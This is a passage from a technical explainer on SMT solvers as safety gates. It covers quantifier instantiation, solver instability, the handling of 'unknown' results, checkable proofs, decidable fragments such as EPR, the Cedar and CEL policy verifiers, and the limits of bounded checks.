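The term f(0) matches with x = 0 and gives f(1) > f(0). That instance contains the new term f(1), which also matches. After three instances the solver has 0 < f(0) < f(1) < f(2) < f(3) < 0, a contradiction. Without the last line the query is satisfiable, but each instance still creates the term that triggers the next one, a matching loop that would run forever.

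Most solvers guard against loops by limiting depth. Terms in the original query have depth 0, and a term that an instance creates is normally one level deeper than the term that triggered it. A limit of 3 is enough for the query above. If its last line were f(1000) < 0, a limit of 100 would make the solver give up on an unsatisfiable query. As an alternative, *A Formal Model to Prove Instantiation Termination for E-matching-Based Axiomatisations (Extended Version)* (2024) gives people who write axioms a way to prove in advance that their triggers can't loop.

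When no matches remain, the solver has an assignment that satisfies every instance it made, but some other instance might still fail. So when a "for all" statement has to hold, pattern matching alone can return unsat or unknown but never sat. According to Shah and colleagues, program verification tools rely on this method and typically switch off model-based instantiation. When a proof fails, users of these tools get an unknown or a timeout instead of a confirmed counterexample.

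### Model-based instantiation

Model-based instantiation can return sat. The solver guesses a complete model, tests each "for all" statement in it, adds an instance wherever a test fails, and repeats. The earlier query about a refund without approval shows the difference. Its rules, for all x, are "if Refund(x) then Auth(a(x))" and "if Refund(x) then Before(a(x), x)". The other lines are Refund(r) and "not Approved(r)". Herbrand's procedure never stops on this query, but guessing models can settle it in two rounds:

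1. The lines without quantifiers make Refund(r) true and Approved(r) false. The solver fills in the rest of its guess by making Refund true of every event and the other predicates false everywhere.
2. It tests whether some x breaks a rule under this guess. The refund r breaks both, because Auth and Before are false everywhere.
3. It adds the instances for r, which require Auth(a(r)) and Before(a(r), r).
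4. Its new guess makes Auth and Before true everywhere. No x breaks either rule, so the solver returns sat.

In the resulting model, every event is a refund and comes before itself. This is odd, but the rules as written allow it, which proves that they don't guarantee approval. An engineer who wants to exclude this model can add a rule that no event precedes itself and run the query again.

Ge and de Moura's slides for *Complete Instantiation for Quantified Formulas in SMT* (2009) give an example that ends in unsat. The query contains the rule "for all x, f(x) < 0" along with f(a) = 1 and f(b) = −1. The solver guesses that a is 2 and that f is 1 at 2 and −1 everywhere else. This guess violates the rule at 2, the value of a, so the solver adds the instance f(a) < 0, which contradicts f(a) = 1.

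To add an instance, the solver needs a term for the value at which the test failed. It completes its guess so that any value without a term in the query behaves like one that has a term, so a rule that fails anywhere also fails at a value that has a term. Ge and de Moura prove this for rules whose variables appear only as arguments of uninterpreted functions and predicates, and extend the result to some comparisons and offsets. Each failed test therefore produces an instance that rules out the guess.

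If the rules can generate only finitely many terms, the procedure always ends. Several of the decidable fragments in the next section rely on this. Otherwise, the procedure may run forever. With the seniority rules, every guess with finitely many approvers has someone at the top with no senior, so the test fails, the solver adds another approver, and the next guess fails in the same way. The test itself is a query without quantifiers, but if the rule multiplies integer variables, no algorithm can answer every such query.

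### Learned instantiation

Both methods can overwhelm a solver with useless instances. *Finding Conflicting Instances of Quantified Formulas in SMT*, by Reynolds, Tinelli and de Moura, attributes much of the difficulty to E-matching producing too many instances, and looks specifically for instances that conflict with the solver's current assignment. More recently, *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) uses a language model to propose, based on the query, a small set of values for the variables in rules about arrays. The solver then concentrates on the resulting instances.

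A bad proposal at worst wastes time. It can't cause a false unsat, because every instance follows from its rule. A sat answer needs more care, because a model of the proposed instances may break the rule for a value that wasn't proposed.

### Same query, different answer

A solver's answer can depend on details that don't change the meaning of the query, such as variable names or the order of the lines. Engineers call this proof instability. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues reduce one case to a tiny query. In the shop's terms, the query asserts that refund 7 was in cash or by card, "Cash(7) or Card(7)", and that for all x, neither Cash(x) nor Card(x) holds. The trigger for the second assertion is Cash(x).

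The query is unsatisfiable, but Z3 returns unknown half the time when it branches at random. It has four equally likely first moves. Setting Cash(7) to true or Card(7) to false makes Cash(7) true, so the trigger fires and Z3 returns unsat. Setting Card(7) to true or Cash(7) to false makes Card(7) true, which is enough to satisfy the first line. A standard optimisation then skips Cash(7) as irrelevant, so the trigger never fires and Z3 returns unknown.

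A query from the verification tool Dafny behaved similarly. It succeeded with every random seed, but failed with every seed after Dafny gave the variables standard names, because Z3's ordering of the alternatives depended on the names.

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, made the first large measurement of solver instability. They took 17,043 queries from six verified software projects and produced variants of each by shuffling its lines, renaming its symbols or changing the random seed. They called a query unstable if Z3 solved between about 5 and 95 percent of its variants within 60 seconds. With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6 percent of queries were unstable overall, and 5.0 percent in the worst project. Raising the limit to 150 seconds barely changed the share.

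Solver upgrades also caused instability. Between two versions of Z3 released less than a year apart, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of them to two small changes in how Z3 orders alternatives, which its developers later fixed. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Quentin Ochem, chief product officer of the verification company AdaCore, reported that code he had proved correct seven years earlier, and had not changed since, no longer passed the company's newest prover. An AI agent repaired the proof in about an hour, though he had expected the job to take several days.

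Evans, Hansen and Shorter measured instability in other uses of solvers in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (October 2026). They ran Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 reordered queries from bounded model checking, symbolic execution (which explores a program's paths with unknown inputs) and the annual solver competition. They changed only the order of the lines and set a time limit of twenty minutes. If every variant of a query finished, they called the query unstable when the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as the mean. If some variants timed out, they used a success-rate test like Mariposa's.

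Among randomly chosen queries, between 0 and 9 percent were unstable, depending on the source and the solver. Among queries that had already timed out on at least one solver, the range was 1 to 29 percent, with the highest rate for Z3 on model-checking queries. These figures aren't directly comparable with Mariposa's because the queries, time limits and changes differ, but they show that instability affects both solvers and is more common among harder queries. The effect isn't universal, though. In *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026), reordering groups of constraints changed the running time by more than 25 percent, but it had no such effect on the time needed to reach unsat.

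Researchers disagree about how much of this instability is inevitable. Every solver for a hard problem needs heuristics, and heuristics sometimes fail. But *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* examined eleven unstable queries by hand and traced six to bugs in Z3, two to bad settings and three to misunderstandings about triggers. The queries weren't chosen systematically, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In one of the badly configured cases, Dafny's depth limit let Z3 unfold the definition of 2^n only 32 times, too few to compute 2^64. Z3 still succeeded when it happened to explore the smaller powers first, because it could then reuse their unfoldings.

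Much of the remaining instability came from the depth limit. A solver can reach the same term by a short route or a long one, and the depth Z3 recorded for the term depended on the order of exploration. If the recorded depth was too high, the limit blocked the next instance and the solver returned unknown. Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 to keep the smallest depth found so far, and tested the change on 55 difficult queries from Mariposa, with 100 variants of each and a 60-second time limit. Queries whose variants gave both unsat and unknown fell from 27 to 4. Across the 5,500 runs, unknown answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779. The change has been part of Z3 since version 5.0.

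Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78 percent of the instability in existing sets of program-verification queries to lines that the proof doesn't need. A safety team can apply this finding by sending the solver only the rules that are relevant to the action being checked. Dropping a rule is always sound, because adding it back can't make an unsatisfiable violation query satisfiable.

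### What a timeout means

For anyone acting on the answer, a timeout is a kind of "unknown". The solver has found neither a proof nor a model, and as the previous section explained, no computable time limit is long enough to conclude that no proof exists.

The reason for an unknown affects what to try next. If no trigger fired, the solver may stop within milliseconds, and a longer time limit won't help. If it reached the depth limit, raising that limit might help. After a timeout, more time sometimes works, though Mariposa found diminishing returns. If the query is unstable, the solver may succeed on a reordered version.

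Time limits also make a check's result depend on the machine's speed and load. The same refund could pass when the machine is idle and fail when it is busy. Some solvers can limit steps instead of time, which gives more consistent results across computers. Zhou and colleagues warn that the step count often leaves out part of the work and isn't comparable between solver versions.

### What a safety gate may do with "unknown"

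A safety gate is a program that runs a solver query to decide whether to allow an action. The gate allows the action if the answer is unsat and blocks it if the answer is sat. The designer can choose whether the gate blocks the action, allows it or passes it to a person when the answer is unknown.

Blocking on unknown, or failing closed, keeps the gate sound but refuses some safe actions. Suppose the shop's gate uses only pattern matching and handles 1,000 refund requests, of which 970 are safe and 30 break the rules. The solver proves that 960 of the safe requests are safe. The other 10 safe requests and all 30 violations come back as unknown, because pattern matching can't return sat. Blocking on unknown refuses 10 legitimate refunds and pays no improper ones, while allowing on unknown pays all 1,000, the same as having no gate.

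Model-based instantiation would let the solver identify many of those violations. But if the gate allows requests when the solver returns unknown, a customer could still get around the rule by submitting a request that is too hard to check. Suppose the rule caps a customer's total refunds, and the solver has to unfold the definition of that total once for each refund. With a depth limit of 100, a customer who splits one claim into 150 linked refunds makes the solver return unknown and receives the money. A slow query is enough for this, even if it is decidable. Blocking on unknown would defeat the trick, although a flood of slow requests could still delay everyone else's.

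Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A refund can be delayed, but a relief valve must open before the tank bursts. Systems like the valve's controller need a fallback action that engineers have proved safe in advance.

Passing unknowns to a person makes sense if there are few of them and a reviewer has time to look. In the example above, a reviewer would see 40 requests, 30 of them violations. The solver can help by supplying its candidate violation. If the rules have no quantifiers, the reviewer's software can put the candidate's values into the query and confirm the violation immediately. For unknowns that can't be confirmed this way, the gate is only as reliable as the reviewer, and an attacker who can easily generate unknowns can also tire reviewers out.

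If a query returns unknown, a gate can run it again with a new seed, a different line order or another solver. It can accept an unsat from any of these runs, since a correct proof of one version proves them all. If a query like the one about cash and card had an independent one-in-two chance of being solved on each run, ten runs would all return unknown about one time in a thousand. Real failures are often correlated, so the gain is usually smaller. Each extra solver also adds another program whose bugs could produce a false unsat.

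### Proofs that another program can check

Researchers have found errors in existing solvers, which are large programs. Shah and colleagues counted 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5. A false sat makes the gate block a safe action, but evaluating the model usually exposes the error. A false unsat lets a violation through and leaves no model to inspect, so a gate needs a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

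For the query that ended in 0 < f(0) < f(1) < f(2) < f(3) < 0, the proof can be short. It lists the instances of the rule for x = 0, 1 and 2, and a lemma that these three inequalities can't hold together with f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0. The checker confirms that each instance comes from substituting a number into the rule, that the lemma is correct arithmetic, and that the Boolean steps combine them into a contradiction. The checker doesn't have to search for the right instances, which was the hard part.

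Producing proofs can slow solvers down. Shah and colleagues tested solvers on 11,674 Dafny queries with a 60-second limit. Z3 solved 98.0 percent when it didn't produce proofs and 66.5 percent when it did. On queries from another verification tool, F*, producing proofs made almost no difference. The comparison favors Z3 without proofs, since all the queries came from projects that developers had already verified with Z3. Perhaps because of the overhead, program verification tools don't check solver proofs in practice.

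Shah and colleagues' solver, Sundance, has about 13,600 lines of code and writes a proof for every unsat answer. It solved 73.7 percent of the Dafny queries, more than Z3 or cvc5 did with proof production switched on. A separate checker accepted every proof from the evaluation except one, on which it timed out. The checker still relies on other SMT solvers to confirm the theory lemmas, so solvers remain part of the trusted code, but they only have to answer small, separate questions.

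A gate that requires checked proofs should treat a missing or rejected proof as unknown. With Z3 on queries like Dafny's, the gate would then refuse almost a third of the actions that Z3 could have cleared without a proof.

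## Decidable fragments and what they cost

Engineers can restrict what the rules can express instead of improving the solver. Several fragments of first-order logic are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula in the fragment is satisfiable. If a violation query is in one of these fragments, a solver with a suitable method returns "unknown" only when it runs out of time or memory. However, rule authors have to simplify some rules and give up others.

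### Rules without functions

The fragment verification tools use most is the Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey class, or EPR ("effectively propositional"). Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel proved it decidable in 1928, and Frank Ramsey extended the result to formulas with equality in 1930. An EPR formula contains constants and predicates but no functions. When all its quantifiers are moved to the front, every "there exists" must come before every "for all". "Some manager approves every refund" fits this pattern, but "every refund has a manager who approves it" doesn't.

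Suppose the shop wants to stop two employees from approving each other's refund requests. Its rule is that for all x, y, u and v, these four statements never hold together:

- Requested(x, u)
- Approved(y, u)
- Requested(y, v)
- Approved(x, v)

The rule also stops employees from approving their own requests. To check this, the solver looks for a violation, in which a person a requested a refund r and also approved it. It replaces each of the rule's four variables with a or r in every possible way, which gives 2^4 = 16 instances. When x = y = a and u = v = r, the rule doesn't allow Requested(a, r) and Approved(a, r) to both hold. This contradicts the violation, so the query is unsatisfiable.

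The reverse does not hold. If the shop only forbids employees to approve their own requests, the violation involves two employees, a and b, and two refunds, r and t. The rule has two variables, so it has 4² = 16 instances over these four objects, and none of them conflicts with the violation. The solver returns sat, with a model containing only these objects in which a and b approve each other's requests.

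Four objects are enough to settle this question because every satisfiable EPR formula has a model with at most as many objects as the formula has constants and existential variables (or one object, if it has neither). Any model of the formula, even an infinite one, can be reduced to this size by giving a new constant to each object that the "there exists" quantifiers refer to, then discarding every object without a constant. A "for all" statement that was true of every object is still true of the ones that remain. Since EPR has no functions, no term can refer to a discarded object, so the remaining objects still form a model.

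With this property, an unsat answer over the named objects holds for every domain, including infinite ones. A bound that an engineer picks without such a theorem does not guarantee this.

### Counting the instances

A rule with k universal variables has n^k instances over n objects. With five objects, a rule with four variables has 625 instances and a rule with ten has 9,765,625. With a hundred objects, a rule with four variables has 100 million.

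If each rule has at most a fixed number of variables, say four, the number of instances grows only polynomially with the number of constants, and the problem is in NP. Without such a limit it is NEXPTIME-complete, as Harry Lewis showed in 1980. The problem is harder without the limit because a predicate with many places can describe a very large table. For example, with the constants 0 and 1 and a predicate with twenty places, the first ten places can give a row number in binary and the last ten a column number. The predicate then describes 1,048,576 cells, and a short list of rules can constrain all of them. Cook's method of writing a computation as a table can therefore encode exponentially long computations in a short formula.

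No algorithm can decide all EPR queries in polynomial time, even if P equals NP. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm, and every problem solvable in exponential time can be reduced to EPR satisfiability in polynomial time. SAT, by contrast, has no polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ, which no one has proved.

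These are worst cases. A solver that adds instances as needed may use only a few. The proof about employees approving their own requests needed one instance out of sixteen.

### Sorting the objects

Most queries involve several kinds of objects, and many-sorted logic gives each kind its own domain, or sort. If the five objects above are two employees and three refunds, the rule against mutual approval has 36 instances (2 × 2 × 3 × 3) instead of 625.

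Sorts also prevent some functions from generating infinitely many terms. The rule that every refund has an earlier authentication is outside EPR, because Skolemisation turns its "there exists" into a function, a(x). In the query about a manager's approval, this function made Herbrand's procedure generate new terms such as a(a(r)) forever. If refunds and authentications are separate sorts, the function applies only to refunds, so a(a(r)) is no longer a term. Only r and a(r) remain, and the solver can return sat after finitely many instances.

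*Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) describes a general test that uses a graph with a point for each sort. The graph has an arrow from sort A to sort B for every function from A to B, and wherever a "there exists" over B follows a "for all" over A. If the arrows form no cycle, the formula is stratified. Its constants and functions then generate only finitely many terms, so if the formula is satisfiable, it has a finite model. The authentication rule creates an arrow from refunds to authentications. If the shop adds "every authentication belongs to some refund", a second arrow completes a cycle and there are infinitely many terms.

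The number of terms can still be very large. If a function from each sort to the next takes two arguments, two objects in the first sort can produce 4 in the second, 16 in the third, 256 in the fourth, 65,536 in the fifth and more than four billion in the sixth.

### Other decidable fragments

In 1915, Leopold Löwenheim proved that monadic logic, which allows only one-place predicates, is decidable. With k predicates, an object can have at most 2^k different combinations of properties. Without equality, no formula can distinguish two objects with the same combination, so every satisfiable formula has a model with at most 2^k objects.

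The two-variable fragment allows two-place predicates but only the variables x and y, which a formula may reuse. It can express "Every refund x has an earlier authentication y that some employee witnessed" because, after stating that y came before x, the formula doesn't refer to the refund again and can reuse x for the employee. Michael Mortimer proved in 1975 that every satisfiable formula in this fragment has a finite model.

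Hajnal Andréka, Johan van Benthem and István Németi introduced the guarded fragment in 1998. It allows any number of variables, but each quantifier needs a guard, an atom that contains all the free variables of the formula it guards, as in "for all x and y, if Before(y, x) then …". The rule that if x is senior to y and y is senior to z, then x is senior to z involves three variables, so it is outside the two-variable fragment. It is also outside the guarded fragment, because Senior has only two places and can't guard all three variables.

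In the table, 2EXPTIME and 2NEXPTIME are the doubly exponential counterparts of EXPTIME (exponential time) and NEXPTIME, with limits such as 2^(2^n) steps.

| Fragment | A rule it can state | A rule it can't state | Complexity | Finite models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | No two employees approve each other's requests | Every refund has an earlier authentication | NEXPTIME-complete | Yes, at most one object per constant and existential variable |
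| Stratified, many-sorted | Every refund has an earlier authentication | Every approver has a senior approver | NEXPTIME-hard, in 2NEXPTIME | Yes, at most one object per term |
| Monadic | Every refunded order was paid | Every refund came after a payment | NEXPTIME-complete | Yes, at most 2^k objects for k predicates (without equality) |
| Two-variable | Every approver has a senior approver | Seniority carries over | NEXPTIME-complete | Yes, at most exponentially many objects |
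| Guarded | Every approver has a senior approver | Seniority carries over | 2EXPTIME-complete | Yes |

None of these fragments can express all three seniority rules, because together the rules have only infinite models. EPR can express that no one is senior to themselves and that seniority is transitive. The two-variable fragment can express that no one is senior to themselves and that everyone has a senior.

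### Infinite models that a solver can check

A fragment can be decidable even if some of its satisfiable formulas have only infinite models, as long as each of those formulas has an infinite model with a finite description. *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* (Elad and Shoham, 2026) uses this approach to prove that several extensions of the stratified fragment are decidable. Its symbolic models describe an infinite domain using formulas of another theory, such as linear integer arithmetic.

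The seniority rules become an example if seniority is a total order, meaning that of any two approvers, one is senior to the other. Let the domain be the integers, let Senior(x, y) mean x > y, and let the senior approver of x be x + 1. After replacing each symbol with its definition, the rules become statements about integers:

- for all x, not x > x
- for all x, y and z, if x > y and y > z, then x > z
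- for all x and y, x > y or y > x or x = y
- for all x, x + 1 > x

Each of these is a sentence of linear integer arithmetic, which is decidable even with quantifiers. All four are true, so the rules are satisfiable. In the previous sections, an engineer had to guess that the integers might be a model. For these fragments, Elad and Shoham prove that every satisfiable formula has a symbolic model, so a program can find one by trying every possible description in turn. If it also searches for a proof of contradiction at the same time, one of the two searches always succeeds. This argument alone gives no bound on the running time.

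One copy of the integers isn't always enough. Suppose the company has an owner who is senior to everyone else, and every other approver has a senior who isn't the owner. The chain of approvers then rises forever but stays below the owner. The integers in their usual order can't represent this, because only finitely many integers lie between any two. A symbolic model represents it with two blocks, one containing all the integers and the other only the owner, and defines every integer as junior to the owner. To verify that seniority is transitive, the program checks the eight ways x, y and z can fall into the two blocks, each of which gives one question about integers.

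The proof that symbolic models exist starts from an arbitrary model of the formula and groups its objects by which basic statements they satisfy, such as "x is the owner" or "x is junior to its own senior approver". The formula contains finitely many such statements, so there are finitely many groups, and each becomes a block. The difficult part is choosing formulas for the order and the functions that agree with every group.

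The result requires strict limits on the rules. Only one sort may have functions that lead back to itself, and that sort must have an order. Apart from the order's own axioms, a rule may use only one variable of that sort, and no predicate or function except the order may take two arguments of that sort. Functions also can't be nested on a variable, which excludes "Large refunds need the approval of your senior's senior" because it would need f(f(x)).

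Elad and Shoham prove decidability for six kinds of order. Two of them are the total order, which an earlier paper had covered, and the prefix order, in which the objects before any given object form a chain, like the folders that contain a file. The other four add requirements to these two, for example that every function moves upwards and every object has an immediate successor. For prefix orders the base theory is strings instead of integers. An example is a network in the shape of a binary tree, where the root sends messages to its two children and every other node may only pass on what it has received. The safety property is that whenever a node has received a value, one of its ancestors has sent it. The stratified fragment can't express this system because the left-child and right-child functions map nodes to nodes, which forms loops.

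An infinite counterexample can also help people correct their rules. In the seniority example, an engineer can see from the term x + 1 that the chain of seniors never ends, and can probably fix the rules by exempting the person at the top. Changing the order to fit the fragment needs more care, because making seniority total excludes companies in which two approvers have equal rank. The stricter rules are an under-approximation, so a sat answer also holds for the original rules, but an unsat answer might not, because the only violation might involve two approvers of equal rank.

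### What a restriction does to the verdict

Fitting rules into EPR usually means dropping facts, so the model over-approximates the system. A "safe" verdict therefore also holds for the real system, but a reported violation may be false.

Suppose a shop ships everything free and its code allows a refund when amount ≤ total, where total = price + shipping and shipping = 0. A solver can immediately prove in linear arithmetic that no refund exceeds the price. EPR has no addition, so an engineer could turn amount, price, total, shipping and zero into plain constants and ≤ into a predicate. Four axioms state that ≤ is a total order, and the longest has three variables, so it has 5³ = 125 instances. But this encoding no longer relates the total to the price, so the solver returns sat, with a model in which the amount equals the total and exceeds the price.

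This is a false alarm, and adding the fact "if shipping = zero then total = price" removes it. The fact holds for the actual numbers, so it can't exclude a real violation. If the engineer forgets such a fact, the worst result is another false alarm, but adding a false statement can hide a real violation.

The query can also replace a function with a predicate, such as price(x) with Price(x, p), which means that refund x has price p. EPR can express that no refund has two prices, but not that every refund has one. The solver may therefore report a violation that involves a refund with no price, which the shop's database doesn't allow.

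### Fitting Paxos into EPR

Padon and colleagues applied these ideas to Paxos, a family of protocols that lets a group of computers, or nodes, agree on one value even if some nodes stop and some messages are lost. The nodes vote in numbered rounds. Before proposing a value in a new round, the proposer asks the nodes to join. A node that joins reports its latest vote and promises to take no further part in earlier rounds. Once a majority has joined, the proposer must propose the value from the latest vote reported, or any value if there were no votes. If a majority votes for the proposal, the nodes have decided on its value. The safety property is that the nodes never decide on two different values.

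Checking this for any number of nodes and rounds took several changes to the description of the protocol.

- Round numbers became objects with a total order, because the proof needs to compare rounds but never to add them.
- Majorities became objects of a new sort, called quorums, with a predicate for which nodes belong to which quorum. One axiom replaces all counting: any two quorums share a node. With five nodes, for example, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share node 3.
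- Two new predicates replaced statements with "there exists".

The new predicates were needed because of a cycle between rounds and nodes. Padon and colleagues prove safety with an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Its central part is that if a value is proposed in some round, then for any earlier round and any other value, every quorum contains a node that has left the earlier round without voting for the other value. This puts "there exists a node" after "for all rounds". The protocol's rule for proposing a value requires every node in a quorum to have sent a report naming a round, which puts "there exists a round" after "for all nodes". The two dependencies form a cycle, so there are infinitely many instances.

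The predicate joined(n, r) breaks the cycle. It is true when node n has sent a report for round r, regardless of the report's contents, so the proposer's rule no longer needs "there exists". A similar predicate, left(n, r), is true when n has joined some round later than r.

The first attempt then produced a false alarm, a state that the real protocol can't reach. In that state, joined(n, r) was true although n had never sent a report, so the proposer overlooked an earlier vote. A rule that every joined node has sent a report would have excluded the state but brought back the cycle. Padon and colleagues instead changed the description so that the proposer looks directly at the nodes' past votes, not at their reports. They used the solver to prove that this gives the same result as the original in every reachable state. The safety proof succeeded after they added two more conditions that need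 only "for all".

"Paxos Made EPR" applies the same method to five variants of Paxos, with mostly the same new predicates. The published rule for proposing commands in one variant, Stoppable Paxos, did not fit into EPR, so the paper replaces it with a rule that permits more behaviour and proves that even this looser version is safe.

The table gives Z3's average running times in seconds for checking each main invariant on a laptop, over ten runs with different random seeds. The last three columns give times for the original descriptions, without the new predicates, limited to two values and a fixed number of rounds. Runs that reached the 300-second limit count as 300 seconds.

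| Protocol | EPR, any number of rounds | Original, 2 rounds | Original, 8 rounds | Original, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxos | 1.0 | 1.2 | 86 | 278 |
| Multi-Paxos | 1.2 | 1.2 | 107 | 229 |
| Vertical Paxos | 2.2 | 27 | 209 | 274 |
| Fast Paxos | 4.7 | 3.7 | 127 | 300 |
| Flexible Paxos | 1.0 | 1.1 | 100 | 275 |
| Stoppable Paxos | 3.8 | 186 | 300 | 300 |

No EPR run timed out, and run times barely varied between seeds. Z3 did not finish on any of the original descriptions without a limit on rounds. EPR's worst-case complexity therefore mattered much less here than the cycles did.

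People still had to write the protocol description, the invariant, the new predicates, the rewritten steps and the conditions that justify the rewriting, and revise them whenever the solver returned a counterexample. Padon and colleagues acknowledge that this takes expertise, and that some safe protocols may have no invariant that fits into EPR. Their proofs cover the protocols' designs, not the programs that companies run.

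### Cedar: a policy language designed for analysis

Paxos's designers didn't have a solver in mind, so others had to adapt it afterwards. A company that creates its own rule language can build in the restrictions from the start. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source language from Amazon for rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it.

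The language leaves out features that would make analysis undecidable or slow. Its rules have no side effects and no general loops, and the 2024 version allowed multiplication only by a constant. The type system is also strict. For example, it doesn't accept a record with extra fields where one with fewer is expected, because that would complicate the translation for the solver.

One of the paper's examples is a to-do list application. Its rules let everyone create lists and view the lists they own, and a separate rule forbids interns to create lists. Suppose a developer tries to simplify these rules by merging them into one that excludes interns. The solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other denies. It finds an intern's request to view their own lists, which the original rules allow and the merged rule denies.

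Group membership is the hard part of the translation. Cedar groups can contain other groups, so membership must be transitive, and no group may contain itself. Stating these conditions for all groups takes quantifiers, which lead to timeouts and unknown answers, according to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026). Cedar's translation states them only for the users, groups and resources that the rules under analysis can refer to. The resulting query has no quantifiers and uses a decidable combination of uninterpreted functions and parts of the theories of bit-vectors, strings, finite sets and data types.

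Without the quantifiers, the solver's model may break the membership rules elsewhere. Torlak gives an example from a learning platform, where a rule lets everyone take introductory courses in the category "CS". The check looks for a request that the rule allows. The solver returns a course that belongs to "CS" and to a category called "All", but in its model "All" also contains itself. The rule never depends on what contains "All", so the analysis can repair the model by keeping the solver's answers for everything the rule can refer to and putting everything else in no group. The result is a valid set of users, courses and categories in which someone can take the course, and the developer can test it against the real rules.

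This repair step let Torlak prove in Lean that the analysis is both sound and complete, so every violation it reports is real. The proofs assume that the solver is correct. According to Cedar's documentation, they also cover only inputs in which every reference points to something that exists and group membership contains no cycles. Amazon's older tool Zelkova is sound but incomplete, so it can report violations that aren't real.

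The proofs took about 505 hours, compared with 111 for the code they cover, and exposed subtle errors in the translation. Torlak tested the analysis on eight example applications. The median query took less than 40 milliseconds, and the largest application needed 448 queries, which took 7 seconds in total. In three of the eight applications, the analysis found rules that were redundant or that another rule made ineffective.

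These guarantees cover the rules but not the application's data. If the platform puts a premium course in the wrong category, Cedar will correctly apply the rule for that category and give access to the wrong people. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon also uses Cedar to decide which tools an AI agent may call. Before deployment, an automated check looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect.

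### Google's verifier for CEL

Google took a different approach with the Common Expression Language (CEL), an existing language that developers can extend with their own functions. They use it for short conditions, such as those that decide what may run on a Kubernetes cluster. In August, Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a Z3-based verification framework for CEL. Google presents the framework partly as a check on rules that AI agents write or rewrite.

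The framework can compare two versions of a rule. In one of Google's examples, the original allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an AI agent might shorten it to "production and port 80, or port 443". CEL applies "and" before "or", so the new version also allows port 443 outside production, and the verifier returns that case. In another example, a rule should cover every request but only covers ports up to 80 and above 1024. The verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample, one of 944 ports that the rule misses.

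Because CEL is flexible, the verifier can't always reach a verdict. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that no one has described to the solver, the verifier returns "Inconclusive", which is why, according to Google, every violation the verifier reports is real. The verifier searches nested data, such as lists of lists, only to a depth that the user sets, because unlimited quantifiers could make the solver run forever. Google's announcement does not explain what a "Verified" result guarantees about data nested more deeply.

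Google chose to report "Inconclusive" so that a false alarm wouldn't stop a team's automated build. For a safety rule, this default fails open, meaning that a real violation that depends on a custom function could go into production. A team can fail closed by also blocking deployment on "Inconclusive", and can reduce the number of blocked changes by describing its custom functions to the solver.

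## Bounded checks and what they leave out

An engineer whose rules fit no decidable fragment can still get answers from a solver by limiting the size of the cases it checks. A bounded check covers every case up to a chosen size, length or number of steps. Tools often report a pass as "no violation found", and the meaning of that result depends on what the engineer limited.

### Four kinds of bound

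A bound on the number of objects, often called a scope, limits the domain. With a scope of five employees and five refunds, the solver considers every way up to five employees could request and approve up to five refunds. A bound on steps limits how long the system runs, for example to the first twenty events of a day. A bound on input size limits the data a program receives, for example to a file of at most one megabyte, but not how long the program runs. A bound on instantiation depth limits the terms the solver may substitute into a "for all" rule. Z3 uses such a limit to stop matching loops.

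| Bound | What "no violation found" asserts | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| At most n objects | No interpretation with n or fewer objects obeys the rules and contains a violation | A violation that needs n + 1 objects |
| At most k steps | No run reaches a violation within k steps of the start | A violation at step k + 1 |
| Input of at most N bytes | No input of N bytes or fewer causes a violation, however long the program runs | A violation caused by a longer input |
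| Instantiation depth at most d | After unsat, that no violation exists in any domain; after unknown, nothing about safety | After unsat, nothing; after unknown, a violation of any size |

Bounds on objects, steps and input size remove behaviours from the model of the system. The model then under-approximates the system, so an unsat result may not hold beyond the bound. A depth limit instead removes instances of the rules. Fewer instances allow more interpretations, so the limit over-approximates, and an unsat result holds without restriction. If the solver reaches the limit without finding a contradiction, it has shown only that the instances it tried don't exclude a violation. If a tool prints "no violation found" both for this outcome and for unsat, its users can't tell whether it proved safety or stopped at the limit.

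### Twenty refunds and one more

Suppose the shop refunds at most 50 dollars at a time and has a daily limit of 1,000 dollars, but no code enforces the daily limit. The guard looks at each refund separately. Let t₀ be the total at the start of the day, and let tᵢ be the total after the i-th refund, whose amount is aᵢ. A check of k steps contains these lines:

- t₀ = 0
- tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ and 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 50, written out once for each i from 1 to k
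- at least one of t₁, …, t_k is above 1,000

A script writes a separate copy of the second line for each step, so the formula has no quantifiers. It is therefore in linear integer arithmetic, which is decidable.

With k = 20 the solver returns unsat, since twenty refunds of 50 dollars total exactly 1,000 dollars, which does not exceed the limit. With k = 21 it returns sat, for instance with 21 refunds of 50 dollars, which total 1,050. An engineer who checked only 5, 10 and 20 steps would have seen three passes and missed the violation at 21. All three passes are correct, since no day with twenty or fewer refunds exceeds the limit.

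The number 21 comes from the amounts in the rules. If the shop raised its daily limit to 10,000 dollars, the shortest violation would take 201 refunds, and a check that used to find the error would start to pass.

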